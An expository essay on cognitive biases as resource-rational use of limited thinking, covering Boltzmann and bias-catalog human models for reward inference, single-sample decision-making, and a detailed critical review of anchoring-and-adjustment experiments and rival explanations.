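# Cognitive biases as the best use of limited thinking, and what this offers to reward inference

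## Bias catalogs, reward inference and the idea of resource rationality

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments or choices from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice, in which people take the action with the best average outcome). Psychologists have reported dozens of biases, and for a long time most psychologists took them as evidence that people are irrational. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose in *Resource-rational analysis* that many biases may instead result from a mind making good use of limited time and computing power. This explanation matters for reward inference, the part of AI research that tries to work out what people value from what they do, because a system that misinterprets a person's biases will also misinterpret their values.

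*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets the habit. An algorithm that observes this person's smoking could conclude that the person likes smoking, or that the person would rather be a non-smoker and keeps failing to act on that preference. Either conclusion may predict future smoking well, so predictive success doesn't establish whether the choice to smoke reflects a value or an error.

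### Running a model of the person backwards

Reward inference can treat this as a problem for Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{reward}) \times P(\text{reward})$$

A reward, here, is a function that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The last term is the probability the learner assigns to each candidate reward before observing the person, and the term on the left is the probability it assigns afterwards. The observations affect that probability only through the middle term, which is the probability that someone with those values would behave this way. This middle term is the human model, and reward inference runs it backwards, from behavior to values.

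An invented example shows how much the inferred reward can depend on the learner's model of the human. Suppose a learner initially assigns equal probability to a reward that favours smoking and one that favours quitting, then observes a person smoke on five days in a row. Its model gives a person who values smoking an 88 percent chance of smoking on any day, and a person who values quitting a 12 percent chance. After five days, the odds are about 21,000 to 1 that this person values smoking. If the model instead allows for craving, so that a person who values quitting still smokes on 80 percent of days, the odds after the same five days are only 1.6 to 1.

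The most common human model is the Boltzmann model, which researchers also call noisy rationality. Better options are more probable, and the probability grows with the exponential of their value:

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of option $i$, and $\beta$, the rationality parameter, sets the amount of noise. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random; as $\beta$ grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best option. With two options the formula becomes a logistic curve in $\beta(r_1 - r_2)$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune language models using people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Developers typically use one value of $\beta$ for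 all annotators and comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed how a learner can treat many kinds of feedback besides comparisons as Boltzmann choices from a set of options, even where nobody has written the options down.

The Boltzmann model can't represent a consistent preference for the worse option. For any $\beta$ above zero, a Boltzmann chooser takes the better of two options more than half of the time. No positive $\beta$ can therefore account for a person who smokes daily but would, by their own judgement, be better off without cigarettes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, conclude that if the model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can recover the correct reward by inverting it. How often this causes problems in practice is less clear. Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of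 Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that a Boltzmann model approximates many known systematic biases tolerably well, provided that the learner estimates $\beta$ instead of assuming it.

### Writing the biases in by hand

The other option is to model the errors explicitly. Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value a person places on a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Their formula multiplies the value of an outcome at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets the steepness. Someone who discounts like this may take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, and then switch to the 100 dollars when day 30 arrives.

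They tested the inference on a simulated walker in a small grid town. Over three outings, the walker ate at a donut chain twice and at a vegetarian café once. Using a model without time inconsistency, they inferred that the walker prefers donuts and that the café visit was noise. When they included hyperbolic discounting, they instead inferred, with a probability of only 0.59, that the walker prefers the café and had twice given in to temptation on passing the donut shop.

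Add more errors in the same manner and the result is a bias catalog: a rational chooser with separately specified biases attached, each with its own formula and parameter. The clearest specimen comes from Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines perfect planning:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

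In words, the value of a situation $s$ is what the best action $a$ yields on average, counting the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation $s'$, which a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces slightly. Chan and colleagues altered this equation one part at a time.

| Bias | Change to the planning equation | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random error (Boltzmann) | A softened maximum replaces the strict one | $\beta$ |
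| Illusion of control | The planner raises each outcome's probability to a power and rescales | $n$ |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes gain probability in proportion to the exponential of their value | $\omega$ |
| Loss aversion | Rewards shrink to $\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$, and losses count $c$ times as much | $c$ |
| Duration neglect | The most intense moment replaces the sum of all moments | $\alpha$ |
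| Short-sightedness | The discount factor falls, or planning stops after a few steps | $\gamma$ or $h$ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The planner divides reward plus future value by one plus $k$ times the future value | $k$ |

In their simulations, a learner that assumed such a person was a Boltzmann chooser could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. This is a good reason to model people's errors.

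Work on language models also uses lists of named biases. Horter and colleagues had a language model judge, for each comparison, how likely it was that the annotator's chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias, and they lowered $\beta$ for the suspect comparisons. They tested this on two collections of questions, one covering 8 biases and the other 30, though they excluded stereotyping from the second because it is a social bias. Their method gives suspect answers less weight but doesn't model the direction or strength of the bias, so it discards information that a full human model would use.

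Tversky and Kahneman, who founded the modern study of biases, traced them to heuristics, fast mental shortcuts that sometimes lead to errors. Lieder and Griffiths point out that psychologists have since proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation, or what will result. A catalog of biases for reward inference has the same problem, because its entries come from tasks that somebody has already studied. When the person moves to an unfamiliar task, the modeller has to guess which entries apply, how strongly, and how they combine. Chan and colleagues varied the biases in their catalog one at a time, but they acknowledge that real people show a mix of irrationalities, some of them not yet discovered.

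### From "good enough" to the best program a machine can run

A theory that derives the shortcuts from something more basic could, in principle, supply those missing predictions. The search for one started with Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who argued in the 1950s that decision rules have to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least 5 dollars may take the second, because all its payoffs exceed 5 dollars, without looking at the other five.

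Simon's general idea became known as bounded rationality, and the term spread faster than any precise account of it. Lieder and Griffiths complain that later work on biases often used the term loosely, without saying which limit was at issue or how it constrained performance. The claim that people have limits is compatible with infinitely many mechanisms.

In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson introduced a precise procedure called rational analysis. The modeller specifies the goals of a mental capacity, describes the environment it is adapted to, makes minimal assumptions about computing limits, derives the best behaviour, compares it with the data, and revises the model. This explained some apparent errors as sensible responses to a world unlike the laboratory. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that tails is more likely after a run of heads.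 But because rational analysis assumes as little as possible about computing limits, it can't explain biases that come from those limits.

Computer scientists had meanwhile run into the same difficulty with machines. A program that computes the perfect action too late is useless, so the perfect action is the wrong standard for a real machine. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, developed bounded optimality as a replacement. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would perform better. Some program always meets this standard, since it only has to be the best of those available. Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable in practice and that one can construct programs that provably have it. They also suggested, more tentatively, that it could define the whole field of AI.

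Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, applied the standard to people and named the result resource-rational analysis. They proposed separating two steps that Anderson's procedure had combined. The modeller first works out the ideal solution without any limits, then separately models the mind's machinery as a set of elementary operations, each of which uses some of the mind's limited resources.

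### The definition and the method

Lieder and Griffiths define the resource-rational heuristic as the one that maximizes the expected value of the result minus the expected cost of getting it:

$$h^*(s_0, B, E) = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid h, s_0, B, E\big] \Big\}$$

The symbols carry most of the theory:

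- $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that a brain $B$ is able to execute. Counting and recalling a memory may be among the elementary operations while applying Bayes' rule is not.
- $s_0$ is the starting point: what the person has observed, together with what the person already believes.
- $E$ is the environment, and $u(\text{result})$ is the value of the judgment or decision that comes out.
- $t_h$ is the time that the heuristic takes, $\rho$ is the amount of mental resources that it ties up, and $\lambda$ is the price of those resources per unit of time.

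The cost is an opportunity cost, because effort spent on one decision is unavailable for the next. Satisficing fits the formula. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that, for certain problems in which information is costly, satisficing with an adjustable threshold for "good enough" is the best strategy. The formula also bears on reward inference, because the function $u$ represents what matters to the person, which is what a reward learner is meant to recover.

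One objection to the formula is that someone too short of time to find the best gamble is also too short of time to find the best way of looking for one. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never solve the equation themselves. Evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved it for most everyday decisions, and people apply the simple rule that resulted. Evolution needs strong pressure over a long period to do this, and learning needs enough relevant experience. There is little reason to expect the optimum where a situation is new, or rare and inconsequential, or where many different rules would do almost equally well. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and offer a weaker version of the formula, in which a heuristic only has to do well on average across the environments consistent with the available information. Even then, they don't expect a perfect fit, because the processes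 of adaptation have limits of their own.

In practice a resource-rational analysis runs through five steps:

1. Describe the mental task as a problem and state its ideal solution.
2. Posit the kinds of algorithm that the mind could use to approximate that solution, what their operations cost, and how much extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the algorithm with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
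4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where they differ, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The third step can add new shortcuts to the list of known ones. In one application, participants chose between bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. Lieder and colleagues had a computer derive the best strategy for low-stakes problems in which one outcome is much more probable than the rest. The strategy is to look only at what each bet pays under that outcome, stop at the first payoff that is high enough, and take that bet. No one had described this heuristic before. In a follow-up experiment, people used it specifically on the problems for which it is best.

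The fifth step is the risky one. If modellers can keep adjusting the assumed limits until the model fits, critics can object that any behaviour can be made to look optimal.

### One sample at a time

In much of this work, the basic operation of the second step is drawing a mental sample, which means thinking of one possible outcome, hypothesis or value, with more probable ones coming to mind more often. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that people base decisions on very few samples. In one experiment, participants heard how long a cake had been in the oven, such as 45 minutes, and guessed its total baking time. The median guess matched the best possible prediction, but individual guesses were spread out much like real baking times, as if each participant had thought of one or a few cakes and based the guess on them.

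Vul and colleagues calculated how much accuracy people lose by deciding this way between two options, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or by the tunnel. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the driver knows, that the better-looking route is in fact faster. A driver who could use all that knowledge would always take that route and be right with probability $p$. A driver who imagines the traffic once and goes by that single sample takes it only with probability $p$, and so is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.7$, that is 58 percent rather than 70. If every $p$ from one half to one is equally likely, the average accuracy is 50 percent for a blind guess, 67 percent for one sample, 70 percent for three samples and 75 percent for the full calculation, so most of the benefit comes from the first sample.

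Sampling also takes time that could be spent making more decisions. Suppose that acting takes one second, a correct choice earns one dollar and a wrong one costs nothing. In 100 seconds a person can make 100 blind guesses and expect to earn 50 dollars. If drawing a sample also takes one second, a person who draws one per decision can make only 50 decisions and would have to get them all right to earn as much, so it is best not to sample at all. The best number of samples depends on the ratio of acting time to sampling time and on the penalty for errors. When a mistake costs as much as a success earns, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best for all ratios below about 10. When there is no penalty for mistakes, the ratio has to be at least 2 for any sampling to be worthwhile.

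In Lieder and Griffiths's simpler version of the result, one sample is best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. That falls within the range Vul and colleagues report for mistakes that carry a penalty. When mistakes carry no penalty, the simpler version is wrong at the low end of its range, where acting is quick relative to simulating and guessing without any samples is better. In both versions, the best number of samples increases with the stakes.

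A person who bases each decision on one sample will show a well-known bias called probability matching. Over many repetitions of the same choice, they pick each option about as often as it turns out to be right, although they would succeed more often by always picking the likelier one. Under Vul and colleagues' assumptions, this bias follows from the value of the time that more samples would take. Researchers have also used sampling to derive many other biases, including the influence of an arbitrary starting number on estimates and the disproportionate weight people give to extreme events.

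### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of such results tend to slide between three statements that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a bias can be derived from some limit on thinking, meaning that the biased strategy is the best available for some set of mental operations and the time or effort each one takes. A proof or simulation is enough to establish this, and Vul and colleagues do so for probability matching. This doesn't show whether people have those operations or need that much time or effort to use them.

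Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. By their standard, a heuristic must be the best one for people's actual limits, so researchers have to measure those limits separately, for instance by timing elementary operations. Such measurements are scarce, and modellers often estimate the limits from the same behaviour they want to explain. Existing comparisons between people and the optimum give mixed results. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but their mental steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time. In simple perceptual decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, people collect more evidence than is optimal and so think too long, although the usual complaint is that people think too little.

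The last claim is that the bias is therefore not a mistake. Lieder and Griffiths are not quite consistent on this. They present resource rationality as a method for turning assumptions about goals and limits into exact models, and deny that it is a new standard for assessing human judgment. Later in the same article, they call it a more realistic normative standard and suggest reserving the term "cognitive bias" for violations of it. The more cautious position is easier to defend because, by their own account, a derived heuristic can serve as a standard only after someone has measured the limits it is based on.

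The second claim is the most useful to a reward learner, because a theory that predicts which shortcut a person will take is a human model. The third claim can mislead the learner. For example, a driver who imagines the traffic once, takes the tunnel and gets stuck in a jam may have followed the best policy for someone with little time to think. The driver still wanted the faster route, so a learner that infers a preference for the tunnel has the reward wrong.

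## Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was larger or smaller than the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, people who had considered 65 percent gave higher estimates than people who had considered 10 percent (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, 2010).

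Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the starting number the anchor. An anchor is "provided" when the experimenter supplies it, as in the wheel experiment, and "self-generated" when people recall it themselves. For example, Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often think first of 212°F, the boiling point at sea level. Researchers have since found anchoring in house appraisals, credit card repayments, personal injury verdicts and the sentences that legal experts propose.

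Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but usually adjust too little. This doesn't explain why they stop so soon. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2017) derived the early stop from a tradeoff between time and accuracy. Each further adjustment takes as long as the one before it but improves the estimate by less, so at some point another one isn't worth making.

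### A random walk from the anchor

When Vul and colleagues argued for deciding on a single sample, they assumed that people can draw one from their beliefs in a single operation. For complicated questions even that may take too much computation, so Lieder and his co-authors broke the operation down into smaller ones. They describe what a person knows about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every possible value. The person never surveys the whole distribution and only has to compare two values at a time:

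1. Take the anchor as the current estimate.
2. Think of a small change, upwards or downwards with equal probability.
3. If the new value is more plausible than the current one, move to it. If it is less plausible, move to it only some of the time: half the time if it is half as plausible, and so on.
4. After a fixed number of these steps, report the current estimate.

Written out, with $\hat{x}_t$ for the estimate after $t$ steps, $\delta$ for the proposed change and $K$ for what the person knows, the rule in the third step is

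$$P(\text{accept } \delta) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(X = \hat{x}_t + \delta \mid K)}{P(X = \hat{x}_t \mid K)}\right)$$

In an example with invented numbers, someone answering the Everest question starts at 212°F. Her knowledge of altitude and air pressure makes values around 170 most plausible, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. If she considers 207, she moves there because it is 2.4 times as plausible as 212. If she considers 217, she moves there only 37 percent of the time because it is 37 percent as plausible as 212. Averaged over both directions, one five-degree proposal lowers her estimate by about 1.6 degrees.

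Statisticians call this kind of procedure Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each new estimate depends only on the previous one and on chance. If the walk continues for long enough, it visits each value in proportion to its plausibility, wherever it started, so its stopping point is a fair sample from the person's beliefs. The walk must sometimes move to a less plausible value, because if it accepted only improvements, it would settle on a single peak in plausibility.

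Values from early in the walk still lie close to the starting point. Statisticians usually discard them, and often let the chain run for thousands of steps first. A person in a hurry has to report one of these early values, and the remaining question is how early. Lieder and his co-authors assume that the number of steps minimizes the expected error plus the cost of the time:

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|x - \hat{x}_t|\,\big] + \gamma\, t \Big\}$$

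Here $x$ is the true value and $\gamma$ is the penalty for one step, relative to the penalty for being wrong by one unit. The total penalty for time grows linearly, while the bias shrinks geometrically, staying below $M r^t$, where $M$ is a constant and $r$ is below one. Most of the improvement therefore comes early. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman calculated in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, using an earlier version of the model, that about ten steps or fewer are best over a large range of penalties. After so few steps, the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

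The argument requires only that the brain improve its estimate bit by bit, with diminishing returns. Many procedures work this way, so the argument doesn't depend on the brain using this particular algorithm.

### A toy case

The trade-off is easiest to see without the randomness. Suppose the anchor is 30 units from the truth, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and each unit of error adds a one-point penalty. After $t$ steps the bias is $30 \times 0.9^t$.

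| Steps | Bias left | Total cost at 0.6 points a step | Total cost at 1.2 points a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 23.7 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 17.0 | **22.4** |
| 16 | 5.6 | **15.2** | 24.8 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 17.2 | 32.2 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 24.4 | 48.4 |

With a penalty of 0.6 points per step, the best number of steps is 16, which leaves 5.6 units of bias. Taking 40 steps would almost remove the bias, but it would raise the combined penalty for steps and bias by more than half. If the penalty is 1.2 points per step, the best number falls to 9 and the remaining bias roughly doubles, to 11.6 units.

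So far the number of steps has been tailored to an anchor 30 units away. If a person could tailor it afresh to every anchor, the anchor's distance would hardly affect the remaining bias. At 0.6 points a step, another step is worth taking as long as a tenth of the remaining distance is worth more than 0.6 points, that is, while more than 6 units remain. Someone who starts 10 units away would take 5 steps and stop with 5.9 units left, and someone who starts 90 units away would take 26 steps and stop with 5.8. The bound on the remaining bias in the earlier version of the model doesn't depend on the starting distance either. It is $c / \log(1/r)$, where $c$ is the relative cost of a step.

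People don't behave like this. Russo and Schoemaker asked business students to compare the date of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe with an anchor, a number made from their own telephone number plus 400, and then to estimate the date. The students' average estimates rose in a straight line as the anchors increased from about 500 to about 1300, although the correct answer was always AD 451.

In the 2017 version of the model, bias can grow with the anchor's distance from the truth because the model sets the number of steps in advance, to suit the average problem a person meets. With the number fixed at 16, an anchor 10 units away leaves 1.9 units of bias and an anchor 90 units away leaves 16.7. Fixing the number in advance is also psychologically reasonable, since a person who knew how far the anchor was from the truth would already know the answer.

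### Ten findings and the parameters behind them

Lieder and his co-authors then simulated ten known findings about anchoring. They based the model's beliefs about each quantity on an online survey of about 30 people, who gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence in that range. The researchers turned these answers into a bell curve. For most experiments, this left two parameters to estimate from the data: the average size of a proposed change, and either the relative cost of time or the number of steps.

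They measured the effect of provided anchors with the anchoring index, which is the difference between the median estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups divided by the difference between the anchors. An index of 100 percent means that the median estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. For self-generated anchors they used the relative adjustment, which is the share of the distance from the anchor to the true value that an estimate covers.

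| Finding | What people did | What the model gave | Fitted to the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment from provided anchors | Anchoring index of 48% | 53% | Step size, time cost |
| Too little adjustment from self-generated anchors | 81% of the distance | 81% | Step size, time cost |
| Less adjustment while memorising eight letters | 72%, against 101% without the letters | 83%, against 102% | Step size, a time cost for each condition |
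| More bias from more distant anchors | Estimates rose in a straight line | The same, but too high for the highest anchor | Nothing; values carried over from the first row |
| More bias under uncertainty | Confidence and bias correlate at −0.68 | Uncertainty and bias correlate at 0.59 | Nothing beyond the first row |
| Less bias among the knowledgeable | A high anchor moved only people who knew little | The same | Step size, number of steps |
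| Payment for accuracy helps with self-generated anchors only | 33% more adjustment; no effect for provided anchors | 13 points more; no effect | Self-generated half only |
| Warnings help with self-generated anchors only | More adjustment; no significant effect for provided anchors | 30 points more; 12.5 points more | Self-generated half only |
| Payment helps more when people know which way to adjust | 21% larger effect | 6% larger effect | Step size, a number of steps for each payment level |
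| Payment helps more when the anchor is implausible | Larger effect | 17.8 units, against 0.8 for plausible anchors | Step size, a number of steps for each payment level |

The directions of these effects mostly follow from the principle. Adjustment that stops early ends near the anchor, and the best number of steps falls when thinking takes more effort because the person also has to hold eight letters in memory. A fixed number of steps leaves a bias proportional to the distance of the anchor. The effects of uncertainty and payment depend on how steeply plausibility changes around the anchor.

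The fitted number of steps ranges from 5 to 1,000 across the experiments, and the fitted step size from 0.01 to 488 units. Lieder and his co-authors reply that the quantities being estimated have very different scales, and that a few large steps can move an estimate as far as many small ones. This is fair, but it means we can learn little from the fitted values about how people think.

The experiment with the eight letters shows the problem most clearly. In the 2017 paper, the fitted cost of a step is about 1,500 times higher with the letters than without them. When Lieder and colleagues fitted the earlier version of the model to the same experiment, the ratio was 1.7. Both versions reproduce the larger bias under load, but neither measures the cost of a step. Lieder and Griffiths later required a separate measurement of the limits for any claim of optimality, and these simulations lack one.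 The last two rows of the table are even weaker on this point, because the number of steps there is fitted, not derived from the payments.

The most convincing entries are therefore those whose parameters came from other data. The Attila simulation used values from an experiment on other questions, and the predictions about payment and warnings for provided anchors used numbers of adjustment steps estimated from self-generated anchors.

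### Why payment helps with some anchors and not others

If people stop adjusting because more thought isn't worth the time, paying them for accuracy should reduce the bias. For decades, studies mostly found that it didn't. Simmons and colleagues quote a 2002 review by Chapman and Johnson, who concluded that "incentives reduce anchoring very little if at all". Many psychologists gave up on adjustment as the explanation and turned to selective accessibility. On this account, asking whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles brings to mind facts that fit a river of about that length, and people then base their estimate on those facts. They aren't adjusting from the anchor, so payment can't make them adjust further.

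Epley and Gilovich complicated this by studying self-generated anchors. For example, someone asked when George Washington became president may remember that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776 and adjust upwards from there. Payment and warnings increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not, in the same studies, from provided ones. Epley and Gilovich concluded that anchoring has two mechanisms, adjustment for self-generated anchors and selective accessibility for provided ones, and this became the accepted view. A bias catalog built on it would need two entries for anchoring and a rule for deciding which one applies.

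Simmons and colleagues thought that one mechanism was enough. In their example, you estimate the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering the figure 500,000. Knowing next to nothing about it, you might guess 520,000. If someone then offers you money for accuracy, you might go higher, but you might as easily worry that you had gone too far, or in the wrong direction, and move back. Payment would then make you think harder without moving your answer farther from the anchor.

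Their experiments supported this. People were often unsure which way to adjust from provided anchors, and often believed they had already gone too far. When people knew the direction, paying them did increase the gap between anchor and estimate, whether the anchor was provided or self-generated. In one study, participants knew the direction because the experimenters told them whether the true value was above or below the anchor, instead of asking them.

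The model of Lieder and his colleagues produces the same pattern without anyone reasoning about directions. Suppose the person in the invented Everest example knows much less, so that her belief still centres on 170°F but has a standard deviation of 60 degrees rather than 15. She now finds 217 94 percent as plausible as 212, so she nearly always accepts a proposed move from 212 up to 217. Moves in the wrong direction cancel most of those in the right one, and an average proposal lowers her estimate by only 0.15 degrees, a tenth of the earlier figure. Payment may lead her to take more steps, but with a belief this spread out, they don't move her estimate far.

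This explanation works only if people know less about the questions that experimenters pair with provided anchors, so Lieder and his co-authors surveyed people's beliefs. The standard deviation of a typical belief was about 22 percent of its mean for Epley and Gilovich's questions with self-generated anchors and about 47 percent for the questions with provided anchors. They estimated from the questions with self-generated anchors that payment raised the number of adjustment steps from 5 to 9. In the simulation, this increased adjustment from 66 to 78 percent for those questions and left it at 44 percent for the questions with provided anchors.

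The model fits less well for the study in which Simmons and colleagues told people whether the answer was above or below the anchor. It predicts that payment reduces the anchoring index by 42 percent overall, but the actual reduction was 8 percent. It also understates how much knowing the direction helps. Lieder and his co-authors suggest that the model might do better if it assumed people use directional knowledge to choose their proposals. That would bring it closer to what Simmons and colleagues had proposed in words.

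### Setting the price of time and the price of error

Payment changes only one side of the trade-off. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) varied both sides. Participants learned a bus timetable and saw when the bus had left on ten earlier days. They then read when a man had reached the stop on a given morning and clicked on a timeline to predict when he would get on a bus. The examples gave everyone the same information, which isn't possible with general-knowledge questions because people already know different things.

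Each participant completed four versions of the task, in which they lost either 0 or 30 points per second and either 0 or 10 points per unit of error. There was no deadline. A prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent in the first experiment. The first experiment provided no anchor, so Lieder and colleagues inferred the starting point from the pattern of answers. In the second, participants answered whether the man would leave before or after a given time before making each prediction. Lieder and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first experiment and 60 for the second, and analysed 24 and 43 after excluding people who had misunderstood the task and one with incomplete data.

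Their measure was again relative adjustment, estimated from how strongly each person's predictions followed the true departure times:

| | Self-generated anchors | Provided anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors costly, time free | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Both free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Errors free, time costly | 19.6% | 24.5% |

The theory implies this order, including the near-tie between the two middle rows, where the ratio of the penalties favours neither speed nor accuracy. With self-generated anchors, penalising time reduced average adjustment from 51 to 31 percent, and penalising errors raised it from 32 to 50 percent. With provided anchors the changes were smaller. Penalising time reduced adjustment from 37 to 28 percent and, by the table's averages, penalising errors raised it from 27 to 38 percent. (In their text, Lieder and colleagues give the second change as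 31 to 34 percent, which doesn't match their own averages.) Both effects were statistically significant in both experiments. So people do adjust more from a provided anchor when errors are penalised, at least when they know something about the quantity.

It is harder to say how close this comes to the optimum. Lieder and colleagues describe the trade-off as near-optimal, but their article doesn't report how far people fell from the best possible score. They also point out that testing two levels of each cost can't distinguish gradual fine-tuning from a switch between a fast mode and a slow one. The optimum is obvious in the condition where errors are free and each second costs 30 points, because the best policy is to click at once without adjusting. People still adjusted by about a fifth of the distance, and the margin of error excludes zero. Perhaps they valued being right for its own sake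 as well as earning points, which would be understandable with a cent at stake.

The percentages also don't measure only anchoring. The computer drew the true departure time at random on each trial, so nobody could have known it. Even someone who used all the available information perfectly would have predicted times nearer the average than the real ones, and the regression would have counted this as insufficient adjustment. Comparisons between the four conditions don't have this problem, because the same unpredictability affects all of them.

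In the second experiment, the starting points that Lieder and colleagues recovered from the predictions were also oddly close together, at only 3 minutes apart. In the example scenario the two buses leave 20 minutes apart, so the low and high anchors were 20 minutes apart too. If people had begun from the anchors they were given, the two gaps should be much closer in size. The experiments give good evidence that people put in more effort when errors are penalized more and time is penalized less, but weaker evidence that the effort goes into adjusting away from an anchor.

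### Time limits and rival explanations

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about whether the bus task shows anchoring at all, since it differs so much from the usual experiments. The paper reports four preregistered studies, with 898 participants in total, that used time limits instead of prices. None found more anchoring when participants had less time.

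In their first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after reading a hint that the true length was above or below a certain figure. Anchoring was strong, with estimates averaging 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones. One group had a two-minute limit and took less than half as long as the other, but its anchoring effect was not significantly larger. This result does not fit the model well, because participants knew which way to adjust, so additional steps should have helped.

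However, a time limit only matters if it interrupts the adjustment. Most of the hurried participants got through 12 to 17 rivers, or roughly 7 to 12 seconds per river, and a short walk of the optimal length might be over by then. They also didn't report feeling more time pressure than the other participants. Röseler and colleagues admit that any single study may have used the wrong unit of time, which is why they varied the design. Two of the variations, a visual scale and a forced choice between two answers, produced little or no anchoring, so a time limit had hardly any bias to increase. The researchers conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the adjustment account, though they still consider adjustment models the most promising kind.

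The main alternatives differ in what they take the anchor to change:

- **Selective accessibility** holds that the anchor changes which facts come to mind. It implies that anchors work only when they have something to do with the question, and that the bias depends on what people retrieve. Röseler and colleagues regard later failed tests as having falsified it. Simmons and colleagues, and Lieder and his co-authors, thought that it could operate alongside adjustment, since a person has to retrieve facts before using them to judge which values are plausible.
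- **Scale distortion** holds that the anchor changes how large other numbers seem. After a small anchor, a moderately large number feels very large, so people choose a lower one to express the same belief. If this is right, the anchor should lose its effect when people express their belief without that scale, for instance by naming another river of the same length.
- **The anchor as a hint** means that people treat the number as information, because in ordinary conversation nobody asks whether a quantity is above or below an irrelevant figure. The bias should then be larger when the questioner seems well informed, and it should shrink when people can see that the number is random.

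*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests another possible cause, which is that people avoid estimates that feel too extreme, and an anchor makes estimates far from it feel more extreme. This also predicts that people will adjust too little. To distinguish this from stopping early to save time, an experimenter can change how extreme an adjustment looks while keeping knowledge, payment and time the same. If estimates still shift, the number of adjustment steps can't be the whole explanation.

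An experiment that varied both effort and the anchor's source would separate several of these accounts. If the anchor only sets the starting point, its influence should fade as people think longer, and it should not matter whether the source is well informed. If people treat the anchor as a hint about the answer, it changes their belief, and their final estimate would be shifted however long they thought. Existing studies of payment usually vary only effort.

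### Where the starting point comes from

The model explains what happens after a person has an anchor, but not why they start from that anchor. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the strangest part is that people start from a number that came from a wheel.

Lieder and his co-authors offer several reasons why people might start from the anchor. People may reasonably expect an experimenter to ask sensible questions, so even a random number seems to be one the experimenter considers possible. Successive thoughts are usually related, so the answer to the last question is a good starting point for the next. The provided number may also be the only one in mind, and producing a better one takes effort and knowledge. Finally, a person's own beliefs may be less accurate than the anchor. In the Attila surveys, people who saw no anchor dated the battle to around AD 950 on average, about 500 years too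 late, and most of the anchors were closer to the true date.

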